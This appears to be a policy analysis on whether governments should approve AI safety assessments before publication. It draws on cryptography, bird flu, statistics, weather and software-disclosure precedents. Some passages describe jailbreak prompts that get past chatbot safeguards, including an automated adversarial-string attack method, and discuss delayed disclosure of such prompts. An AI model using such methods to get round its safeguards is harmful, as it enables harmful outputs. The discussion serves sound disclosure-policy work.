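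In 1980, the NSA reviewed grant proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Adleman and Rivest had helped invent RSA, one of the first practical systems for exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key. The NSA said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss NSA funding for the work. The National Research Council notes that taking over the funding would have let the NSA review every proposal for secrecy. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund cryptography.

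The NSF approved Adleman's grant but added a condition. If he produced results that might need classification, he would have to tell the foundation and delay publication for up to 60 days while it reviewed them. If officials classified the results, he would have to help them secure his notes. The condition relied on Adleman to identify such results, and it let him publish if the review took longer than 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, still objected, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment and thought a further duty unnecessary. MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

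Meanwhile, the American Council on Education had set up a group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. It rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the field needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

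Under the scheme the group recommended in 1981, an author could send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delay it requested. An author who disagreed could ask for advice from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to follow the advice. Davida was the only member to vote against the scheme. He feared it would become compulsory, and argued that reviewers could not reliably separate basic research from knowledge about working systems.

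By 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. In 1996, the National Research Council reported that the review scheme was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that there seemed to be no long-term chilling effect. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a 1984 law review article, argued that the scheme had failed. The two judgements are compatible, because a scheme can cause authors little trouble and still not do what the agency wanted. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published despite the scheme, and disliked reviewing papers that had already gone to journals and their referees.

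Secrecy did not always keep cryptographic research from the public. In 1989, Xerox decided at the NSA's request not to publish a paper on encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. Someone who had received a copy for review passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. British government mathematicians had found the main ideas behind public-key encryption by the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997, but American academics rediscovered and published them in 1976 and 1977.

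Even so, the NSA sometimes knew things that academics didn't. The National Research Council describes changes that the agency suggested to the government's Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s. Critics suspected a hidden weakness, and one of the changes, a shorter key, did make the system weaker. But some of the others apparently protected it against a method of attack that few people outside the government then knew. This is some of the best historical evidence for the argument that an official may recognise a danger that an outside researcher can't.

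Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the scheme. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject and used it every day, and problem papers were rare. AI assessors are more numerous and scattered. A voluntary scheme might still suit the handful of organisations that test models for help with weapons, because they form a small community like the one Wallerstein described.

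The NSA also had a conflict of interest that could easily recur with AI assessments. It wanted foreign codes to stay weak enough to break, while American businesses needed strong ones. If an assessor found a flaw in a Chinese model that American spies were exploiting, the spies would want to keep it secret, but businesses that used the model would need a warning.

### The 1985 directive on basic research

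The cryptography dispute was one of several that led the National Academy of Sciences to study secrecy in research. Its 1982 report concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken the country, and it recommended limits on using contracts to control scientific information. President Reagan adopted a similar position in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

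The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes industrial development and research that companies normally keep secret. If national security requires controlling federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the government must classify it. If the work is not classified, agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it unless a statute allows them to.

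An agency should therefore decide whether a project is likely to need classification before it awards the grant, and check again as the work proceeds. Researchers who don't want to do secret work can decline the money. The directive is meant to prevent an intermediate category of papers that are unclassified but still need an official's approval. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed this policy in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and the Defense Department did so again in 2010.

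NSDD-189 points strongly against an approval rule for a university team that uses a federal grant to test public models, but the protection it gives is limited. A president can replace the directive without Congress, and Congress can override it by statute. It also doesn't cover privately funded assessors such as METR, whose freedom to publish depends on the First Amendment and their contracts. Even at a university, work that uses a developer's confidential information may not count as fundamental research.

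### The bird flu papers

The directive's hardest test came in biology. In 2011, two teams independently made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered a bird virus and passed it repeatedly between ferrets, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined an altered H5N1 gene with the 2009 pandemic flu virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, and neither was classified.

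Fouchier described the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so the alarming conclusion was public before any official reviewed the papers. The remaining dispute was about the methods and the exact mutations. The US government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could only advise. In November, the board unanimously recommended that Science and Nature publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government relayed this advice to the journals in December, and they delayed the papers while they considered it. In January 2012, leading flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause eventually lasted about a year.

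The plan depended on giving the full papers to health officials and scientists who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to do this. Export controls complicated sharing the details abroad, and public records law made it hard for the government to keep an unclassified paper confidential. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the papers in full, after a further delay, would be better than publishing them in part.

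The advisory board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died from the virus. The board also heard that countries could use the mutations to look for dangerous strains in birds. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the meeting's agenda and choice of speakers had favoured that outcome. The government accepted the new advice. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

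Dutch officials also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript to Science in the United States, because they considered it sensitive technology under European Union rules. Erasmus applied under protest, received the licence within days, in April 2012, and then challenged the requirement in court. In 2013, a Dutch court sided with the government, ruling that exemptions for basic research and public information did not cover the paper. In 2015, an appeals court set that judgment aside without deciding whether a licence had been required, because Erasmus had already received one and no longer had a sufficient interest in the case. The Netherlands had no law requiring approval for scientific papers, but an export rule written for goods and technical data had worked as one.

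US policy has since concentrated on deciding which experiments to fund, before there are results to publish. A policy issued on the day the board met in March 2012 told agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they could not reduce the risk sufficiently, they could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work in line with NSDD-189, or withhold funding. The government stopped funding some flu and coronavirus experiments from 2014 to 2017, and in 2024 it issued a broader policy that would have taken effect in May 2025. In an executive order that month, President Trump told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, until a replacement policy was ready. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

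AI assessments have no exact equivalent, because the company has usually built the model before anyone tests it. But a funder could require assessors to test models on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. This would be much less intrusive than reviewing the finished report.

A 2005 paper on the American milk supply resembles an AI assessment more closely than the flu research does. Like many AI assessments, it identified a weakness in a system that its authors didn't control, and its readers included people who could fix it. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled how a terrorist might poison the milk supply with botulinum toxin, and recommended better pasteurization and testing. A senior health official called the paper a road map for terrorists and asked the journal PNAS not to publish it. The National Academy of Sciences, which runs the journal, delayed the paper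 for about a month, met with officials and published it in full. The academy's president, Bruce Alberts, said that the important facts were already public and that the analysis could help the country defend itself.

### Specific dangers, decision-makers and leaks

The table compares the strictest control that officials applied or sought in each field.

| Field | How specific was the danger? | Who decided? | Did the work come out anyway? |
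|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very: named materials and weapon designs | Energy Department officials, then a judge if the author resisted | Much of the basic design did; some details are still secret |
| Patents | It varies, and the screening list is secret | The defence agency that requests the order | Mostly unknown, because thousands of orders remain in force |
| Cryptography | Broad: stronger foreign codes and weaker American ones | The author, after advice from the NSA | Yes, with few changes |
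| Bird flu | Quite specific: mutations and laboratory methods | The journals and authors, after government advice; Dutch officials for the export licence | Yes, in full, after a delay of several months |

Officials kept information secret most successfully when they controlled the research as well as its publication. They controlled nuclear materials and employed most of the nuclear experts, and most of the patents kept secret come from work the government sponsored. Academic cryptographers and flu researchers held their own results and could often find another publisher, so officials had to persuade them. AI assessors who use public models are in a position like the cryptographers', while those who need a classified laboratory are closer to the nuclear weapons scientists.

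The flu board reversed its advice within five months, even though it could point to particular dangerous mutations, because it had learned more about the virus and about the practical difficulty of sharing a redacted paper. Its first advice was public, so scientists could dispute it and supply the missing information. An inventor under a secrecy order has much less chance of doing that, and outsiders can't check how many of the 6,543 orders still protect anything dangerous.

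## What happened where governments required permission to publish statistics, weather warnings or software flaws?

Most AI assessments report a measurement or warn of a danger, so they are less like bomb designs than like opinion polls, storm warnings or software bug reports, which some governments have also required permission to publish. Tanzania's rule for statistics came closest to a general approval requirement for independent findings, and it lasted nine months.

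### Tanzania's statistics law

Tanzania's Statistics Act of 2015 made it a crime to publish "false official statistics" or information that would distort the facts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania Drops Threat of Prison Over Publishing Independent Statistics* (2019). In 2017 police arrested the opposition politician Zitto Kabwe for remarks about economic growth and later released him without charge.

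In September 2018 the government went much further with *The Written Laws (Miscellaneous Amendments) (No.3) Act, 2018* (Parliament of Tanzania, 2018), which barred anyone from communicating "any statistical information" to the public without the approval of the Statistician General, who runs the National Bureau of Statistics. The definition covered organized information, in numbers or words, from censuses, surveys or administrative data. A charity therefore needed approval to publish the results of a reading test for schoolchildren, as did anyone publishing a rival estimate of national income.

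Another clause banned outright any statistics "intended to invalidate, distort or discredit official statistics". People whose findings differed from the bureau's also had to consult it before publishing. The penalty was a fine of at least 10 million shillings (about $4,400), at least three years in prison, or both. The amendment set no deadline for the Statistician General to answer, listed no grounds for refusal and created no appeal.

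The bureau had already acted against unapproved figures. In August 2017 the market research company GeoPoll published television audience figures without permission, and the authorities temporarily shut down its Tanzanian operations. The dispute ended only after GeoPoll's chief executive met the information minister in April 2018, according to Media Ownership Monitor's *Controlling Facts and Figures*.

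The 2018 amendment then affected the monitor's own work. The project studies media ownership in different countries, and it relied on GeoPoll's figures to identify Tanzania's most influential outlets. Unsure whether the new rule applied, the team asked the bureau for permission in November by email, phone and fax. The bureau told the team to send a printed copy of the report and expect advice within a week of its arrival. While it waited, the team blacked out the audience figures on its website, although it had published the same kind of data for more than 15 other countries. This is a small case, but it shows that a vague rule can lead a cautious author to withhold data even when no official has refused permission or threatened anyone.

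Shortly before the amendment passed, Twaweza, a Tanzanian research group, published a poll showing that President John Magufuli's approval rating had fallen by more than 40 percentage points. The government sent Twaweza's director a threatening letter and confiscated his passport, according to the Center for Global Development's *Tanzania Outlaws Fact-checking, Seeks World Bank Aid to Create New Facts* (2018). Officials did this without the amendment, so the new approval power added to existing pressure.

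### Why Tanzania changed the law

On 2 October 2018 the World Bank (2018) called the amendments "out of line with international standards" and questioned whether it should keep supporting Tanzania's statistical system. The bank withheld up to $50 million, according to The Citizen's *It is no longer a crime to publish statistics in Tanzania*.

The Bank's private objections were more practical. McIntosh (2021), in *New documents reveal more about World Bank and Tanzanian Statistics Act*, reconstructed them from 106 internal documents that an appeals panel had ordered the Bank to release. The Bank bases its loans partly on figures that it or its partners produce. Its country director told the finance minister that the Bank no longer knew how it could use or generate statistics in Tanzania. By March 2019 the Bank was reporting that the law had begun to affect its lending and research.

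Tanzania offered to solve the problem through regulations and invited the Bank to help write them. The Bank declined because it thought the faults lay in the Act itself. It objected in particular that the controls covered more than official statistics and applied before publication. The International Monetary Fund, the European Union and several donor countries made similar complaints.

A defender of the law argued in The Citizen's *Improving or impairing statistics in Tanzania* that approval was meant as a review mechanism and that the Bank was wrong to assume the bureau would abuse it. That might have been a fair reply if the Act had specified what officials should review. It did not, so even an honest Statistician General had no standard to apply when deciding whether the public could read criticism of the bureau's own figures.

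In June 2019, Parliament relented and passed a new amendment. The amendment recognized everyone's right to collect and publish statistics, including figures that differ from the bureau's, and decriminalized publishing independent statistics. It also set up a five-member technical committee to rule on figures the bureau disputes.

Accounts differ on whether that committee acts before or after publication. McIntosh writes that the government kept the right to prevent publication, and the Bank, in its notes on the draft bill, complained of assessment before publication. But Human Rights Watch (2019), describing the law as passed, says the bureau refers figures to the committee after someone has disseminated them. The Legal and Human Rights Centre, a Tanzanian group, likewise told journalists and charities that they could now analyse official statistics and publish the results. If these later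 accounts are right, Tanzania replaced the permission requirement with a procedure for disputing published figures.

Donor pressure was probably important, but only about a fifth of the relevant documents have been released, and Tanzanian officials announced a $1.7 billion financing deal with the Bank two months before the law changed. An AI assessor could not count on an ally like the Bank, which had money to withhold and needed the statistics for its own work.

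Independent figures can also show when official ones are wrong. The Center for Global Development describes how Argentina's government fined a research group for publishing a more accurate inflation estimate than its own. The IMF censured Argentina in 2013, and official inflation doubled when the government revised the series the next year. Argentina punished the group after publication, so the public could still see the better estimate.

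### South Africa's weather warnings

The case for government control is stronger for weather warnings than for statistics, because people may have to act on a warning within hours. If one forecaster tells a coastal town to evacuate north and another tells it to stay put, residents have no time to compare the forecasters' methods. A false alarm can also send rescue crews to the wrong place and make people ignore the next warning.

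South Africa has relied on this argument since 2001, when a law reserved severe weather warnings for the national Weather Service but set no penalty for others who issued them. Parliament of South Africa's *South African Weather Service Amendment Bill* (2011) would have made it an offence to issue a severe weather or air pollution warning without the Weather Service's written permission, punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 5 million rand. Repeat offenders would have faced up to ten years, a fine of up to 10 million rand, or both. The aim, according to the bill's explanatory memorandum, was to have "only one authoritative voice".

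The bill didn't define severe weather, set a time limit for granting permission or make an exception for true warnings. Under it, a farmer who phoned neighbours about a flooded river might have been breaking the law. The Weather Service would have decided which other forecasters could issue warnings, and it had a commercial interest in those decisions because it sells specialised forecasts.

In the South African Government's *Concerns over severe weather or air pollution-related warning provisions* (2012), the environment department defended the clause against public objections. It wrote that hoaxes and misleading warnings had already caused panic, injuries and wasted emergency spending, and that climate change would make credible warnings more important. But it acknowledged that the clause might have unintended effects and invited people to suggest better wording. SAWDIS's *Weather bill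 clause could ban weather warnings* (2012) reported that within weeks a department official, Peter Lukey, told a parliamentary committee that the wording was "far too open-ended" because it made it a crime to issue any warning. The bill was eventually withdrawn, according to IOL's *Controversial weather bill canned*.

The South African Parliament's *South African Weather Service Amendment Bill* (2013) dropped the permission clause but kept the penalties. It criminalised spreading a severe weather warning that a person knows, or should know, is false or misleading. It also criminalised posing as Weather Service staff or copying the service's branding to deceive the public. The National Assembly passed the bill with the support of every party, according to IOL's *Weather bill changes passed*, and it became law as Act 48 of 2013.

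The new version protects official warnings mainly by prohibiting people from imitating them or lying. One clause, however, covers warnings that may cause "undue" alarm, evacuations or economic loss, whether or not they are false. But the definition of a severe weather warning mentions only alerts issued by the Weather Service, so a court might find that the offence doesn't cover a private forecaster's own warning. The 2001 rule that reserves such warnings for the Weather Service also remains, still with no penalty of its own.

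Even the Weather Service must inform the minister before it issues an air quality warning, and must allow a reasonable time to consult anyone whose responsibilities the warning affects. The bill doesn't define a reasonable time. People with asthma might need the warning before the minister has finished consulting.

An AI emergency could justify a single official source of warnings in the same way. If attackers were using a model to break into hospitals, one clear government notice about which systems to disconnect would be more useful than several conflicting ones. Most assessments, though, aren't instructions to act within the hour. A government can also reserve the official label for its own alerts, as South Africa now does with the Weather Service's branding, and let others publish what they find.

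### Japan's permits for forecasters

Japan's permit system for weather forecasting shows that such systems can last. Anyone other than the Japan Meteorological Agency who wants to run a forecasting service needs a permit from the agency's director-general. The *Meteorological Service Act* (1952, Japanese Law Translation) defines a forecast broadly, as the announcement of a prediction based on observations. It separately defines a warning as a forecast that a serious disaster may occur, and largely reserves warnings for the government.

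The permit covers the forecaster, so a company that has one can publish each forecast without asking again. The Japan Meteorological Agency allows itself one month to process an application for certain earthquake forecasts, three months for others and six months for forecasts of volcanic ash. Those waits would be too long for a single forecast, but a company that plans to operate for years can accept them.

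Japan tightened the system in May 2026. Weathernews (2026), a private forecaster, attributes the change to false emergency warnings and to unscientific forecasts that had spread widely online. The agency can now publicly name providers that operate without a permit. The Japan Weather Association, which also sells forecasts, notes that foreign companies also need permission to forecast Japanese weather for users in Japan. Both organisations benefit from rules that keep out unlicensed competitors, so their approval of the system is weak evidence that it improves forecasts.

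Weather forecasting also suits licensing unusually well. A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day, and anyone can check it by the next evening. The agency can therefore judge a company's methods once and rely on its record afterwards. AI assessors, however, change their tests as models change, and it may never become clear whether a model they called dangerous really was.

A Japanese-style rule for AI would go further than the FRONTIER Act's licence, because even a university team would need a permit to post one test of a public chatbot. The team might reasonably decide that one paper wasn't worth six months of paperwork.

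### China's rules on software flaws

Reports of software flaws are the closest match to tests of a model's safeguards, because both can help the maker fix a weakness and help an attacker exploit it. Researchers in many countries use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and publish after the flaw is repaired or an agreed period has passed. China made part of this practice law and gave officials a role in it.

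The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect on 1 September 2021.

| Situation | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| A maker learns of a flaw in its product | It must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days |
| A researcher wants to publish before a repair exists | The researcher must consult the maker and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess the case first |
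| A researcher publishes after a repair | The researcher needs no permission, but must publish the repair or protective steps too, without exaggerating the danger |
| China is holding a major national event | Nobody may publish a flaw without the consent of the Ministry of Public Security |
| A researcher wants to send an unpublished flaw abroad | The researcher may send it only to the product's maker |

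The rules also forbid publishing programs designed to exploit a flaw for attacks. A researcher who waits for the repair can usually publish freely, so the system is much narrower than Tanzania's. But the rules set no date after which the researcher may publish an unrepaired flaw. If the maker never repairs the flaw, its users may never hear about it unless officials agree to early publication.

One early case suggested that officials expected more than the rules clearly require. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The next month the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership on sharing threat information, because the company had not told the ministry promptly. The rules only encourage people who find flaws in other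 makers' products to report them to the government. Alibaba may have had a duty to report the flaw anyway if its own products contained Log4j, but the suspension gave other companies a reason to tell the ministry quickly.

### Did the Chinese state use the reports?

A two-day reporting deadline gives the government information that attackers would value. If a software maker needs 60 days to fix a flaw, officials may know about it for 58 days while every customer is still exposed.

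In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the reports go. The industry ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. The reporting website also asked for details the rules don't require, including how to trigger the flaw, and had an optional field for code that exploited it. Such details can help defenders test a repair, but they can also help intelligence officers break into systems.

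The study shows that spies could plausibly get the reports, but not that they took a particular flaw from the database and used it in an attack. To show that, a researcher would need the date of the report, the date of the first attack and some evidence connecting them. Only people who work for the Chinese government have all three.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* said that Chinese groups' greater use of zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) probably reflected the first full year of the rules. Google and its security company Mandiant attributed seven zero-days to Chinese state-backed groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024. These counts include only attacks that were detected and could be attributed, and the groups can also find or buy flaws themselves, so the figures neither confirm Microsoft's explanation nor rule it out.

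The better evidence of state use comes from before the 2021 rules. At a Chinese hacking contest in November 2018, a researcher won a prize for a way to take over iPhones. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that hackers used almost the same method against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, before Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019. This makes it more plausible that officials would exploit reports they received under the rules, although the method came from a contest.

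The effect on researchers is also hard to measure. Software companies often credit the people who report flaws, so the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) used those credits to study what Chinese researchers contribute. But it came out only a year after the rules took effect, and other events had disrupted the same community, including American sanctions in 2020 on Qihoo 360, a Chinese company whose staff had reported many flaws. Credits could also fall because researchers had started reporting anonymously, and even a steady number would not show what the government did with its copies of the reports.

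### Flaws in AI products

The rules apply to "network products", including software, so they cover ordinary security bugs in AI products. If a researcher in China found that a chatbot's server exposed customers' conversations, they would have to wait for a fix before publishing, and the company would have two days to tell the ministry.

The rules don't define "security vulnerability", so it is less clear whether they cover a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Chinese officials have used the term to include such prompts. In September 2025 the national computer emergency team announced that a public exercise had found 281 vulnerabilities in AI products, 177 of them specific to large models. An assessor in China would therefore be unwise to assume that the rules don't apply to these prompts.

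The rules are much harder to apply to a benchmark score or a finding of political bias, since neither describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit. They are also aimed mainly at activity within China, so they would hardly restrain a British or American team that downloaded a Chinese model and tested it in its own country.

### Papers on the origin of Covid-19

China's restrictions on publishing research into the origin of Covid-19 were broader in one respect, because they covered a whole question instead of a dangerous detail. In April 2020 CNN found notices on the websites of Fudan University and the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan that described three stages of review for papers tracing the origin of the virus. The university's academic committee would check a paper first, then the education ministry's science department, and then a task force under the State Council, China's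 cabinet. Researchers could submit the paper to a journal only after the task force replied. Other papers on Covid-19 needed only the university's review.

Both notices soon disappeared from the websites, but in December 2020 an Associated Press investigation based on leaked documents described a similar system. An order in early March had required central approval for research on the virus and called for officials to coordinate publication "like a game of chess". It threatened to hold violators accountable.

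There were reasonable grounds for some review in early 2020. Scientists were rushing out weak papers, and a false claim about the origin of the virus could have led to attacks on innocent people. But checking quality doesn't require a cabinet task force, and the Chinese government had an interest in the answer because a finding that the outbreak started in a Wuhan market or laboratory would have embarrassed it.

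Nobody outside the system knows how many papers the task force delayed or refused. Chinese scientists took samples at the Wuhan market in January 2020, released a draft paper about them in February 2022 and published it in Nature in April 2023. The head of the World Health Organization said genetic data from the market should have been shared three years earlier. The delay is consistent with censorship, but slow analysis or the scientists' own caution could also have caused some of it.

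In January 2020, China's health authorities barred laboratories from publishing information about the new coronavirus disease without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the genome of the virus anyway on 11 January, through an Australian colleague, and laboratories abroad began designing tests and vaccines from it. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. According to the Associated Press, government laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week earlier, so the work abroad could have started at least a week sooner.

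### Where permission helped, and how little the cases prove

The body that controlled publication usually had something to lose. Tanzania's statistics bureau would have ruled on challenges to its own numbers, South Africa's Weather Service on warnings from possible competitors, and China's task force on a question that affected the country's reputation. An agency that buys AI would have the same conflict of interest if it approved AI assessments.

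Requiring permission was easiest to justify when it served a specific, limited purpose. Withholding a software flaw until the maker repairs it protects customers, and the same reasoning could apply to a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Japan's permits may keep some unqualified forecasters out of the market. Neither reason justifies a general power to control the publication of findings. Tanzania and South Africa both dropped the general permission requirement when they rewrote their laws, but kept a way to deal with disputed figures or false warnings.

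These few cases are weak evidence, though, and they are not a random sample. Tanzania's statistics law and China's Covid-19 rules are well known because people objected to them, while a permit system that drew no complaints would get little press coverage. Tanzania was also restricting its press in other ways. In February 2019 it suspended The Citizen, its main English-language newspaper, for seven days under a separate media law, partly over a report that the shilling was falling. A researcher who kept quiet that year might have feared either law, or the government's restrictions in general.

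South Africa's permission clause never took effect, so it provides no evidence of how such a rule affects warnings. In every country, refused reports are also missing from the record, which could make the harm look smaller than it was. The legal texts are firmer evidence than the reported effects because anyone can check them. Tanzania's amendment set no deadline, and an American bill without one would have the same fault, however different the two governments are.

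## How could a review be designed, and what are the alternatives?

Scher describes government review in a single paragraph, so anyone drafting an approval law would have to work out most of the procedure. Such a law could block publication of a handful of weapons methods a year or delay hundreds of ordinary reports, depending on which reports assessors had to submit and what happened when officials missed a deadline. Most of the alternatives leave the final decision to publish with the assessor, and several are already in use.

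### A review procedure, step by step

Suppose a university team tests five public chatbots to see whether they help with dangerous pathogens. Its draft gives each model's failure rate, explains the method and lists twelve prompts that got past the safeguards.

The law would have to say what triggers submission for review. If the trigger is a subject, such as "any assessment concerning biological weapons", a team assessing that subject must submit its whole draft, even if it found nothing wrong. If the trigger is a kind of content, such as unpublished prompts that would substantially help someone make a weapon, the team submits only its list of prompts. A content trigger also lets the team replace the models' names with labels such as "Model A" and "Model B". An official can still judge whether the prompts are dangerous, but can't so easily protect a favoured company. However, the official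 could try the prompts on public chatbots to work out which model is which.

Each submission would need one reviewer who knows the subject and another who knows how to test models. The Energy Department and the NSA could lend specialists, while an agency that buys no AI could decide whether to approve publication. Reviewers would have to declare any ties to developers and not own shares in companies whose results they review.

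A deadline does little to limit delay if officials can extend it. Under American merger law, companies must usually wait 30 days after notifying the government of a large deal. If officials ask for more information, the wait continues until the companies have supplied it, and then normally for another 30 days. A law on AI assessments could let officials ask questions without extending the deadline.

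Officials could then clear the text, cut parts of it or refuse it. For the pathogen report, they might remove the twelve prompts and leave the failure rates. The law could require them to make the smallest cut that removes the danger and to let the team mark where it was. It could also make every cut expire after, say, 90 days unless a judge extended it, because prompts that have stopped working don't need to stay secret. With patent secrecy orders, the agency that wants the secrecy can renew the order itself, and it tends to do so year after year.

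The team would need specific reasons in order to respond. It could check a claim that "Prompt 7 reveals a step missing from the published literature", but not a bare reference to "national security". If the reason is classified, officials could show it to a lawyer with a security clearance who represents the team. British courts use such lawyers, called special advocates, in secret hearings. Special advocates normally can't discuss the secret evidence with the person they represent, so the team's advocate might never learn that the team had an easy answer.

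For appeals, American officials would probably have to follow the *Freedman* safeguards, which require them to go to court quickly and prove their case. Penalties would also affect the reviewers' workload. If the law punished a team that misread the rule on what must be submitted as harshly as one that knowingly published a weapons method that reviewers had refused to clear, cautious assessors would submit everything.

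### How many reviewers the office would need

A rough calculation shows how much the trigger matters. All the figures in the table are assumptions, including 1,700 working hours a year for each full-time reviewer.

| What officials check | Reports a year | Hours per report | Total hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every assessment, for dangerous content | 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 5.9 |
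| Only reports with detailed weapons or attack methods | 25 | 60 | 1,500 | 0.9 |
| Every assessment, for accuracy, including repeated tests | 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 58.8 |

Six reviewers would cost $1.5 million a year, or $3,000 a report, assuming $250,000 each for salary and overheads. But they can handle 500 reports a year only if the reports arrive evenly, and assessors tend to finish at about the same time after a big model release.

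Suppose 60 reports arrive in one month and 40 in each of the other eleven. The busy month brings 1,200 hours of work, but six reviewers have only 850 hours, which leaves a backlog of 350 hours, or about 17 reports. Each later month has only 50 spare hours, so the office would need seven months to catch up. With eight reviewers, it would catch up in about a week. To recover that quickly, the office would need some idle staff in ordinary months, which legislators may be reluctant to fund.

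Specialisation makes the problem worse. If only one of the six understands pathogens, reviews of biology reports stop whenever that person is ill. The office might do better with a few permanent staff and a list of outside specialists paid by the day, though it would have to check each specialist for conflicts of interest.

### Silence as consent or as refusal

The most important choice may be what happens to those 17 reports if the deadline passes without a decision. If silence counts as refusal, they stay in the queue. Their authors can't tell whether an official has found a danger or hasn't read the report, and they would have to sue to find out. The agency has little reason to hire more staff, because the public can't see what the unpublished reports contain.

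If silence counts as consent, the 17 reports come out unread. If one report in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance that at least one of the 17 is dangerous is about 2%. The agency can reduce that risk by first reading the reports that describe methods in detail, and it has a strong reason to do so because it will get the blame if a dangerous report is published. Drug regulation in the United States already treats silence as consent. A company can generally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects.

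If silence counts as consent, officials under time pressure might issue a hasty refusal on the last day to avoid blame. The rule therefore works only if each refusal must give specific reasons and goes quickly to a judge. Assessors would also have an incentive to submit long, badly organised reports and wait for the deadline. The agency could prevent this by requiring a short form that identifies the passages of concern.

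### Notice and a short embargo

Under a notice rule, the pathogen team would send its draft to an agency seven days before publication. Officials could use the week to warn the team about a passage, tell the developer to repair its safeguards or alert hospitals. They couldn't stop publication themselves, though they could ask a court to.

A week is enough time to read one report but not to rerun its tests, which suits a system meant for urgent dangers. The law would need an exception for cases where attackers are already using a flaw and users need a warning at once. It would also need a rule that the week never restarts, even if the team corrects a mistake.

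The main risk is informal pressure. An official who can't forbid publication may still phone the university's president, and a university that depends on federal grants may give in. Congress could require the agency to log every contact about a draft and publish the log with the report. The agency would also need strict rules against leaking findings to the developer's rivals or to investors.

### Coordinated disclosure

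Computer security researchers have a more developed system of delayed publication, called coordinated disclosure. Unlike China's rules, it sets a fixed deadline, so a product's maker can't delay a report indefinitely.

The usual limits range from about six weeks to four months. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes flaws after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days to publish the details, which gives users time to install the update. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allows 120 days.

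Fixed deadlines for publication sometimes produce bad results. In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft had asked Google to wait and complained that customers might suffer. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers that had already scheduled a fix. This made the rule more sensible without involving an official, and the researchers kept control of publication.

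A 90-day limit would often be too long for AI. Five newer models would appear in that time at the pace of Google's releases in autumn 2026. Developers may also not need 90 days, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter without waiting for users to install anything. A limit of 14 or 30 days would be more reasonable for most prompts that defeat safeguards.

Some of these flaws cannot be fully fixed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, described an automated way to find strings of characters that made several companies' chatbots answer harmful requests. The researchers told the companies before publishing. Developers could block the particular strings, but the method could produce new ones. An assessor who finds such a flaw must either wait indefinitely or publish an attack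 that still works. One compromise is to publish the general method and the success rate but hold back the strings that work best. For an open-weight model, a delay would mainly give businesses time to switch to another model.

The assessor can publish some information immediately and delay the rest. In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing each flaw within a week of reporting it, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. The pathogen team could likewise publish its failure rates immediately and the prompts later, if at all. That would tell customers which chatbot was weak without showing them how to exploit it.

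### Public reports with confidential annexes

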